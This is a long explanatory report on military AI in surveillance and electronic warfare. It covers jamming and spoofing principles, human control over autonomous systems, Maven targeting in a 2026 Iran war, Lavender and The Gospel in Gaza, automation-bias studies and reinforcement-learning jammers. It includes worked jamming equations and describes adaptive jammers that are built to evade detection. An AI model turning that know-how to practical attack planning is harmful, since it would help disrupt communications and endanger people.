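# Military AI in surveillance and electronic warfare: faster decisions, international stability and the rules that apply

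## Electronic warfare, military surveillance and autonomy

Electronic warfare (EW), which US military doctrine calls "electromagnetic warfare", is military action to use, deny or protect the use of the electromagnetic spectrum, mainly radio and radar. Armed forces need the spectrum to communicate, navigate, find targets and guide missiles, so each side tries to protect its own use and deny the other's. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) that this contest is more than a century old. Armed forces began using artificial intelligence (AI) much later. They use it to sort images and signals from surveillance, recommend targets and, increasingly, work out how to jam or deceive an opponent's equipment.

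### How a receiver works and how it fails

A radio receiver's antenna collects all the energy that arrives on its frequencies, including other people's broadcasts and natural noise. The receiver's circuits search that mixture for a known pattern, such as a code or a pulse of a certain length. They can find the wanted signal only if it is strong enough compared with the rest, so an attacker can hide it by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Unless the designers have added an identity check, the circuits also accept any signal with the right pattern, so an attacker can deceive the receiver by imitating that pattern.

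Jamming means transmitting energy that stops a receiver from recovering the intended signal. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer whose unit jams Russian drones compares a drone's radio link to a rap song playing from a speaker. The crude way to jam it is to drown it out with a much bigger speaker, but a listener might still pick out the words. Playing another rapper at the same speed works better, because interference that resembles the signal is harder to filter out than plain noise.

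What counts is the strength of the jamming relative to the signal, and for radar the arithmetic is simple. A radar sends out a pulse and measures the echo. The pulse weakens with the square of the distance R on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo fades as 1/R⁴. Noise from a jammer on board the target makes the journey only once and fades as 1/R². Divide one by the other and the jammer's advantage is proportional to R²:

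jamming ÷ echo ∝ (jammer power ÷ radar power) × R²

The jammer's advantage is therefore four times as great at 100 kilometres as at 50, and at some shorter distance the echo is stronger than the noise. Bronk (2025), in *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, calls this the radar "burning through". He adds that modern radars also change frequency quickly and filter out other signals, so a distant jammer now needs more power and a more precisely tailored transmission than it did against older radars.

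Spoofing means transmitting a false signal that a receiver accepts as real, so it depends more on resemblance than on power. The Ukrainian unit sent drones a copy of the command that tells them to drop their link and reconnect. The drones dropped the link, failed to reconnect and fell. Bronk describes radar jammers that record the incoming pulse and send back slightly altered copies, so that the radar displays a target at the wrong distance or in the wrong place. The operator of a jammed radio usually knows that something is wrong, but may not notice a good false signal.

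### Attack, protection and support

American doctrine divides electronic warfare into three parts. One of them, electronic attack, disrupts or deceives an opponent's receivers, as when an aircraft jams an air-defence radar so that bombers can get past it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also count high-energy lasers and missiles that home in on a radar's emissions as electronic attack.

Electronic protection keeps one's own equipment working despite interference. A standard example is frequency hopping, which appears in the *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) of a professional association for the field. Two radios change channel together many times a second in a pattern only they share, so a jammer tuned to one channel spoils only a fraction of the message.

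Electronic support means searching for other people's transmissions to identify and locate their sources. A fighter aircraft's warning receiver does this when it picks up a missile battery's radar and shows the pilot the direction it is coming from. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), the resulting catalogue of emissions is used to protect one's own forces and to plan how to deny the spectrum to the enemy.

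Not everyone divides the subject this way. Many combat aircraft carry a small jammer to defend against approaching missiles. Bronk puts it in a separate category, electromagnetic countermeasures, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff count it as defensive electronic attack and note that people often mistake it for protection. The label matters somewhat for what follows because this jammer has the strongest case for acting without a person, given that a missile in flight leaves the crew only seconds to respond.

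### Surveillance by camera, radar and radio interception

Military surveillance is the collection of information about an opponent's forces, chiefly by camera, radar and radio interception. A camera on a drone or satellite records visible light or heat. It emits nothing that could reveal it, and people can interpret the picture, but cloud can obstruct its view. Radar measures distance and works at night and through cloud, but it has to transmit, which can reveal it. Bronk expects that in a war between states, hostile sensors would rapidly detect any active radar emissions from Western aircraft. Radio interception collects what the opponent transmits. Even when analysts cannot read an encrypted message, the direction and character of the signal can show them where a unit is and what equipment it has.

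Electronic support also consists of intercepting signals, often with the same aircraft and antennas that signals intelligence uses. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the two differ in who orders the interception and why. Recording radar signals is electronic support when a field commander orders it to learn which radars threaten his aircraft that afternoon, and signals intelligence when an intelligence agency orders it for its files. The doctrine describes such information as having "two lives", the first in immediate operations and the second in the archive.

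Archived signals are later used in combat. During Russia's invasion of Ukraine, British Rivet Joint aircraft flew over the Black Sea and, Bronk judges, probably recorded the radar signals of a range of Russian air-defence systems and combat aircraft. Analysts must pick each signal out of a crowded spectrum, identify it tentatively and try to match it with a particular system at a known location. They then add it to a threat library, a database of enemy radars and radios used to program the warning receivers of combat aircraft. When one of those aircraft later meets the same radar, its receiver recognises the signal and its jammer can respond. A peacetime surveillance flight is therefore also the first step in jamming, and an opponent watching the flight cannot tell which purpose it serves without seeing its orders.

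Bronk argues that Britain can keep its libraries up to date against fast-changing digital radars only if it spends more and rapidly adopts machine-learning tools. He says such techniques already help potential adversaries develop their own sensors and EW faster.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

Automation, the broadest of these terms, means that a machine carries out a step a person would otherwise do, whether or not the step involves choosing a target. Autonomy concerns who decides, though public debate often treats the terms as one idea. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to weapons and defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." The 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out the deletion, and also that the new text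 defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has hardly changed.

The definition does not mention how sophisticated the software is, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons says the Pentagon's categories rest mainly on the role of the human operator rather than the sophistication of the weapon. AI, by contrast, refers to a technique. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses the term for computational methods that let machines solve problems that previously required human thought, such as interpreting images or processing language.

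AI and autonomy can each exist without the other. A jammer might follow a fixed table in its memory, transmitting response B whenever its receiver detects pulse pattern A. An engineer could have written that table decades ago, and it involves no AI by any modern standard. But the jammer is autonomous if it transmits without anyone's approval. A real example is the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find, attack and destroy radar transmitters from the early 1990s. Even then, it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis for the legal forum Just Security.

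Software that uses machine learning to search drone video, mark what it classifies as rocket launchers and rank them by importance is a decision-support system if an officer chooses which to attack. It may contain a great deal of AI, but it doesn't select and engage targets itself. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) inside an autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon could still be using AI heavily elsewhere. According to Just Security's analysis, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after weapons were fired in the war in Iran, and rules written around the individual weapon may miss those steps.

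Cognitive electronic warfare combines AI and autonomy in software that classifies unfamiliar signals, chooses a response and learns from the result during the mission. A jammer that relies on a fixed table of responses has no response to a radar that is not in its library.

### In, on and out of the loop

The person's role is usually described in terms of a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system needs neither approval nor supervision to act. A single attack drone or self-protection jammer can operate in all three ways.

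| Human's place | Attack drone | Jammer on an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | It finds and tracks a vehicle, and attacks only after the operator confirms the target | The warning receiver identifies a missile radar; the jammer stays off until a crew member presses a switch |
| On the loop | It attacks the vehicle unless the operator calls it off | It starts transmitting by itself; the crew can see this and switch it off |
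| Out of the loop | It searches, selects and attacks with nobody supervising | It flies on an uncrewed aircraft without a radio link and transmits whenever a signal fits its rules |

The same hardware can appear in every row. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone is designed to be able to carry out a whole mission alone. Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, reports that in practice the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts a person in the loop. An outsider who examined the drone could not tell which arrangement its owner had chosen.

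The ability to stop a system also has different effects for attack drones and jammers. An attack drone's supervisor can intervene until impact, after which nothing can be undone. A jammer takes effect almost as soon as it transmits, so its supervisor will nearly always be too late to prevent interference but can end it by switching the jammer off. Switching it off does not reverse what has already happened. A drone that lost its link may have crashed, and the crew of a blinded radar may already have drawn conclusions about what comes next.

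Human approval can be defined loosely. The Pentagon counts a "fire and forget" missile as having a human in the loop because a person picked the target before launch, and it lets an operator select a "specific target group" instead of a single object. Approval is even harder to define for jammers. A crew that sets its jammer to automatic before take-off has in one sense approved every transmission of the flight, though it has not approved any of them individually. Autonomous EW means that the system chooses and starts a transmission without a person approving that transmission, so the term covers this case.

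The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a more flexible standard than requiring a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement, although none exists.

### The claim about speed and war

A recurring worry is that AI in surveillance and electronic warfare speeds up decisions, moves them from people to machines, and so makes war between states more likely or harder to stop. The three parts of this claim do not all have the same supporters.

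Armed forces and their suppliers themselves present faster decisions as a benefit of these technologies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2020 that activity in the electromagnetic spectrum may let commanders decide and act faster than an opponent. In June 2026, President Donald Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The company Scale AI promises AI agents that give a "decision advantage at every echelon of command".

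There is more disagreement about whether decisions pass to machines. The Altius suggests that they need not, since its users reportedly make a decision that the drone could make itself. But in the steps before an attack, software can shape what the officer sees, even when a person formally decides everything.

The other two parts alone do not establish that war becomes more likely. In a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting can help weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This argument concerns how wars are fought, and it could be correct even if fears about how wars start are also correct. Those fears concern inadvertent escalation, in which one side's deliberate act affects the other in a way it did not intend, and the conflict grows too quickly for anyone to correct the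 mistake. It is uncertain whether machines would add much to a danger that comes from governments and their disputes, and better surveillance might reassure a nervous government as often as it rushes one into acting.

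## How AI shortens the path from surveillance to attack

Armed forces call the steps from detecting a target to destroying it the "kill chain". The best-documented software for speeding it up is the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 war against Iran. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) traces Maven to a 2017 Pentagon experiment that helped analysts search drone footage. The software company Palantir has since built a platform that covers the whole targeting process. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the number of users at roughly 80,000, an estimate that rests on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

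### From detection to strike

Suppose a lorry carrying a missile launcher parks beside a warehouse. The first stage is collection, in which a drone films the lorry, a satellite photographs it and an antenna picks up the driver's radio. AI saves little time here, because armed forces already collected far more than anyone could look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. The opponent can cause errors at this stage by putting out a decoy or transmitting a false signal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US group that wants Congress to legislate on military AI, lists electronic warfare among the ways to exploit reliance on targeting software.

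Fusion brings film, photographs and radio signals together at one point on a map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Analysts used to consult separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, says analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. His figures are a recollection and nobody has published a measurement, but they suggest that bringing data together takes much of the time.

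Data fusion is dangerous because an old record looks as current on the map as a new one. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found the United States responsible. The Bulgarian site Money.bg, citing people familiar with the preliminary findings at second hand, reports that planners had relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite pictures show that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. Outdated coordinates would also mislead a planner working on paper, so the case is evidence about the risk of bad data, whatever Maven's role was.

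The next step is classification, in which a computer-vision model, software trained on labelled pictures, finds the lorry in the video and draws a yellow box around it. An anonymous official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times as fast, but the figure is hard to check. These models can fail without warning on scenes unlike those they were trained on. For example, a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do poorly on Russian or German landscapes, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

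A correct label can also lead to a bad decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

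Nomination adds the lorry to a target list, with coordinates and a priority. Maven then lists aircraft or missiles that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems to do this. Staff at Central Command also keep "no-strike" lists of schools and hospitals, and a specialist matches munitions to targets, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Ranking targets can hide doubt about some of them, since one target may rest on three independent sources and the next on a single blurred image.

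An officer then approves or rejects the strike. Software can put the evidence and the options on one screen, but the deliberation itself gets shorter only if the officer deliberates less. After approval, the user can send the order from the same screen and watch the result, though the aircraft still has to fly to the target. Hvylya adds that Central Command typically plans its aircraft tasking orders two days ahead, so saving an hour in analysis may not bring forward a planned strike on a warehouse. The hour matters much more when the target is the lorry, which may drive away.

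### What the figures from Iran show

US Central Command confirmed to Bloomberg that it was using a range of AI tools to manage data, according to *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), published in the war's first week. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, as saying that AI turned processes that took hours or even days into seconds. He did not name any system, and he insisted that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Klare writes that senior officials did name Maven, and said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, according to Newsmax.

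The more detailed accounts come from unnamed people. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude. The Pentagon has since moved to drop Claude after a dispute over terms of use. Two people familiar with the process said that Maven and Claude together had suggested hundreds of targets before the war, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The official who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain told Manson that language models added a further fivefold gain.

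Some figures for the pace of the campaign are counts of targets struck, including one that Vision of Humanity, a site about peace and conflict, attributes to Central Command. Others describe what the software could process, including one in an opinion piece on the Kurdish site Rudaw.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours, over 2,000 within the first week | Central Command, in Bloomberg | Targets struck |
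| Over 5,500 by the twelfth day | Admiral Cooper, in DefenseScoop | Targets struck |
| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | CSIS, in Newsmax | Targets struck |
| Over 13,000 by 9 April | Central Command, in Vision of Humanity | Targets struck |
| 5,000 a day, up from fewer than 100 | Washington Post, as relayed by Rudaw | Targets the software can process |
| 20 staff matching a cell of over 2,000 | Assessment of US Army exercises in 2023–24, quoted by CSIS | Staff needed |

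If Maven really could process 5,000 targets a day, it could handle at least ten times as many as the United States was striking, so something else must have limited the pace, perhaps aircraft, munitions or the time needed for approval. Comparison with the 2003 Iraq war also suggests that other factors mattered more. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Cooper described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq, which American forces carried out without Maven. The system may have made a larger difference to the number of people needed for targeting. In the exercises, about 20 staff matched the targeting cell of 2003, although an exercise is easier than a war.

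A fast campaign can still fail. In late November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking US forces nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### Lavender and The Gospel

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two similar tools in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender concerns people. An IDF (2024) statement acknowledges both as aids to intelligence analysis. Accounts differ on what Lavender does and how carefully officers checked its output.

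The Gospel is less disputed. In a statement quoted by the Northeast Herald, the IDF said that the system uses automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace" and gives a recommendation, which should match the identification a person makes. The Conversation cites a report in the Israeli magazine +972 that the system generates targets "almost automatically", and a headline in The Conversation puts the output at 100 a day.

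The main claims about Lavender also come from +972's interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. In an extract on Longreads (2024), one officer said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each person, mostly to check that the target was male. Fortune could not verify any of this.

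The IDF told The Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the IDF was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did under pressure. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but said it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far analysts combined them with other intelligence.

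Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) doubt the 20-second claim. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, they cite later reporting by The Washington Post and call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, responsibility would move from a hurried analyst to the person who set the threshold, but the number of mistakes wouldn't fall.

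### How many flags are right

The phrase "90% accurate" can mean two different things. If it means that 90% of the people on a list of 37,000 are militants, about 3,700 are there by mistake. If it means that the software finds 90% of all militants, the figure doesn't measure how many other people the software flags.

An invented example shows how large that second number can be. Software watches one million people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

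- fighters flagged: 90% of 1,000 = 900
- others flagged: 1% of 999,000 = 9,990
- share of flags that are right: 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

The software wrongly flags only 1% of people who are not fighters, but these people outnumber fighters so heavily that more than nine in ten flags are wrong.

A second source can make the flags more reliable. Suppose another sensor with the same error rates checks everyone on the list, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. It would confirm 810 of the fighters and only about 100 of the others, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. This is the best argument for fusion, but it depends on the sources being independent. If both systems flag a man because he bought a second-hand phone that once belonged to a militant, the second check repeats the first one's mistake and the reviewer sees two sources in agreement.

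In practice, people do much of the filtering. In another invented example, ten reviewers each work eight hours, or 4,800 minutes in total. If the software nominates 1,000 targets, they have 4.8 minutes for each, assuming no breaks or second opinions. That may be enough time to confirm that a lorry is where the software located it, but probably not to find out who lives in the house next door. At that pace, the team would need about eleven days to review the 10,890 flags in the first example, whereas at 20 seconds per flag they could finish in one.

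### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Reviewers also have to be willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice more readily than its reliability justifies. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the rejection of good advice because it came from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest military experiment on automation bias, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an answer, right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their own. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as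 either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated probability of changing was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Familiarity with AI seems to make people more trusting at first, then less so as it grows. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers to match AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. All these figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often they made errors, because they include respondents who rightly corrected a mistake.

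Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

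Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44% to 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was the more common problem. This figure looks too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, which makes about 519 trials. The study's count is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer simply because they are confident in it.

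The comparison between cadets and civilians is more reliable, and it suggests that training may help. But the cadets were volunteers who made ten decisions in about twelve minutes and were not under fire. The advice was also wrong far more often than an army would tolerate in a working system. This probably made the errors easier to notice, since a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate. More accurate software may therefore leave its users less able to notice the mistakes it still makes.

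Research outside the armed forces gives some reason to think that experts may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested specialists on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake.

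Accidents have happened both when crews relied too heavily on automation and when they rejected its correct output. In 2003 failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn put part of the blame on crews' habit of defaulting to automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

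### Whether faster software can protect civilians

Militaries can use the time that software saves to review strikes more carefully instead of carrying out more of them. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that AI can take over technical details and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law. If software discarded the 900 weakest of the 1,000 nominations in the example above, the same ten reviewers would have 48 minutes for each of the remaining 100. Computer vision might also detect a child or an ambulance that a tired analyst had missed.

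There is little evidence that armed forces use the time AI saves to take more care over targets. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage", The Jerusalem Post reported, but this is the military's assessment of its own conduct. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its best figures are about speed and staffing. Feldstein has the impression that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, which would use up the minutes that Kahn hopes to save.

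Outside researchers can rarely check how AI affects targeting, because they seldom know which strikes involved it. Airwars identifies one exception, a set of US strikes for which Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped find the targets. The Pentagon later admitted the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. One case cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without the software.

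Shabibi tried a broader comparison in Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased and saw no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI necessarily makes strikes safer. It is weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes the software supported, and Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts at the time.

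## How a jammer that learns and acts on its own works

Traditional electronic warfare depends on a threat library, a set of known radar signals and the responses to them. Analysts record the signals and program the responses before the mission. In flight, the equipment can act only on signals that match an entry in the library.

A 2021 feature in the Australian defence magazine ADBR explains why library entries have to be precise. If a programmer set a ship's warning receiver to report every signal between 1.215 and 1.4 gigahertz, in the L band, it would detect air-surveillance radars. But ADBR says satellite navigation, broadcasting and ordinary radio links also use the band, so the alarm would sound almost continuously. The programmer therefore restricts the entry to certain waveforms (ways of shaping a transmission), such as the one a surveillance radar uses to track aircraft.

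An entry this narrow works only while the radar keeps using the same waveform. In older radars the hardware largely fixed the pulse, so a recording could stay useful for years. A software-controlled radar can change the length, frequency and timing of its pulses during a flight, and after an update it may transmit a signal that no analyst has recorded. The warning receiver then finds no match, or matches the signal to the wrong radar. Analysts can write a new entry only after an aircraft brings back a recording, so the first crew to encounter the signal has to fly without one.

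### The cognitive cycle

Cognitive electronic warfare (EW) moves part of the analysts' work into the aircraft. Karen Haigh, who wrote a book on the subject, warns in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* that an unfamiliar emitter can be lethal in less than a minute, which is too fast for anyone to write a new library entry. In *FTCN Replay* (2026), from the trade journal JED, she contrasts the fixed model in an airport luggage scanner with a cognitive system, which keeps learning from its own actions with "minimal human supervision".

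The cycle begins when a receiver records radio signals across a wide range of frequencies. Pulses from many radars arrive mixed together, so software separates them by grouping them by direction, frequency and length, and by looking for regular timing. Pulses at 0, 1, 4, 7, 8, 12, 13, 16, 19 and 20 milliseconds look irregular, but they fit two radars, one sending a pulse every 4 milliseconds (0, 4, 8 and so on) and the other every 6 (1, 7, 13 and 19). If a radar varies the intervals between its pulses, the search for regular timing fails and the software needs other clues.

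The jammer next classifies the signal, which can mean identifying the type of radar or even the individual set. For *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded pulses over the air from 12 software-defined radios standing in for radars, and trained software to tell them apart by small differences in their hardware. With a signal about 300 times as strong as the noise, the best method scored above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When signal and noise were equally strong, its performance fell towards random guessing, which would be right about one time in twelve. These first results come from training and testing within a single recording session. White and colleagues also recorded the radios on the following day and at a different temperature, but these scores do not show whether the software would still recognise the radios in those later recordings.

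The system then chooses a response, transmits it, assesses the effect and updates its estimates for next time. ADBR describes an aircraft that repeatedly encounters an L-band surveillance radar and, shortly afterwards, a higher-frequency X-band radar that guides missiles. Each time, the aircraft's jammer and countermeasures launcher come on. After several flights, the software has learned to associate the sequence with danger and could start the countermeasures without alerting the pilot. An L-band signal alone would produce no reaction.

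In this example the software learns when the countermeasures came on, which is not quite the same as learning when the aircraft was in danger. If crews switched them on unnecessarily, the software would learn to do the same.

### How much jamming reaches the receiver

Choosing a response also means deciding where to put a limited amount of power. The standard relation for jamming a radio link assumes free space, with no hills, buildings or reflections:

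J/S = (P_J G_J / P_T G_T) × (R_T / R_J)²

- J/S is the jamming power divided by the power of the wanted signal, both measured at the receiver.
- P_J and P_T are the powers of the jammer and of the transmitter that the receiver is trying to hear.
- G_J and G_T are the gains of their antennas, meaning how strongly each concentrates its power towards the receiver.
- R_J and R_T are the distances from the jammer and from the transmitter to the receiver.

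The wanted signal travels one way, unlike a radar echo, so it weakens with the square of distance, as the jamming does. The relation also assumes that the receiver's antenna picks up signals equally well from the directions of the transmitter and the jammer, and that all the jammer's power falls inside the channel in use.

If a 10-watt jammer is 2 kilometres from the receiver and a 1-watt transmitter is 10 kilometres from it, with equal antenna gains, the jammer has 10 times the power and is one-fifth as far away. The jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is therefore 10 × 5² = 250. On the logarithmic decibel scale, this is 10 × log₁₀(250), or about 24 dB. Most of the advantage comes from position, since even with equal power the jamming would be 25 times as strong as the signal.

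Now suppose the radios hop among 100 channels. If the jammer spreads its 10 watts evenly over all of them, only a hundredth of the power reaches the channel in use, and J/S drops from 250 to 2.5 (about 4 dB). A jammer that could predict the next channel would keep J/S at 250, the same as if it had spread 100 times the power over all the channels.

### Learning which response works

Engineers often treat the choice of response as reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The state is what the jammer has measured, such as which channels were busy a moment ago. The action is what it does next, such as jamming channel 3 or staying silent. The reward is a number for how well the action worked. In Q-learning, a common method, the software keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for every action in every state, and corrects the entry after each attempt:

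new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and "best next Q" is the highest value in the table for the state that followed. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and α sets how far one attempt can shift the estimate. If the old estimate for jamming channel 3 is 2, the reward is 1 and the best next value is 4, then with γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1 the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 3.8 − 2) = 2.28. The software usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random in case the table is wrong.

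The reward, r, is the hard part to obtain. Jamming is meant to make a message unreadable or an aircraft disappear from a radar display, but the jammer cannot see the enemy's screen to check whether it worked. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (2025) defines the reward of its simulated jammer as minus the victim's data rate. The simulation calculates that rate, but a jammer in the field would have to infer it from what it can observe from outside. If a radio falls silent, the jamming may have broken the link, or the operator may have finished talking or moved to another channel.

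Aissou, Chou and Kim (2026), in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming*, designed a simulated jammer that infers whether its attack is working and whether the victim has noticed. It overhears the short replies in which a receiver reports whether a message arrived intact. A message can fail because of poor reception as well as jamming, and the replies do not show whether the victim has detected the attack. The jammer therefore also monitors a recurring pattern in the victim's signal. The victim changes channel when it detects jamming, so if the pattern fades from the monitored channel, the jammer infers that it has been detected and adjusts its policy.

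In simulation, this jammer was 33% more effective and 67% stealthier than an earlier learned design. Aissou and colleagues generously assumed that it could overhear every reply and could listen while transmitting, with its own signal perfectly cancelled out. If the victim encrypted or hid its replies, for example, the jammer would lose much of its evidence about whether the jamming was working. This problem is older than AI. Haigh told JED that armed forces have historically lagged in monitoring whether their actions have the intended effect.

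### What researchers simulated and what they transmitted

Reinforcement learning can also help the radio being jammed. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a radio link facing a jammer that transmits only when it detects a sufficiently strong signal. The radio chose among 101 power levels based on whether the jammer had hit its previous transmission, and its reward was the link's theoretical data rate. It trained for 20,000 episodes of 200 steps each. When the jammer's detector was free of noise, the learning radio collected a total reward of 36,552, compared with 429 for a radio that always used full power.

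The radio had learned to transmit at low enough power to stay below the jammer's threshold. When the jammer moved closer to the transmitter, the data rate fell suddenly, then recovered as the radio reduced its power again.

The 85-fold gain depends heavily on the comparison with a radio at full power, which is close to the worst choice against a jammer that reacts to strong signals. By the study's formulas, a radio fixed at 19% of full power would never have set off the jammer and would have scored about 30,700 without learning anything. But its operator would have needed to know the jammer's threshold in advance, whereas the learning radio discovered it.

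Each time the jammer moved, the radio adapted within what Sagduyu and colleagues call a small number of episodes. Even ten episodes would be 2,000 transmissions. If a learning jammer needed that many attempts and a person took five seconds to approve each one, adapting would take nearly three hours. A designer could train the software in simulation beforehand and leave only small adjustments for the mission. Otherwise, a jammer that learns by trial and error in combat more or less has to make transmissions that nobody approves individually.

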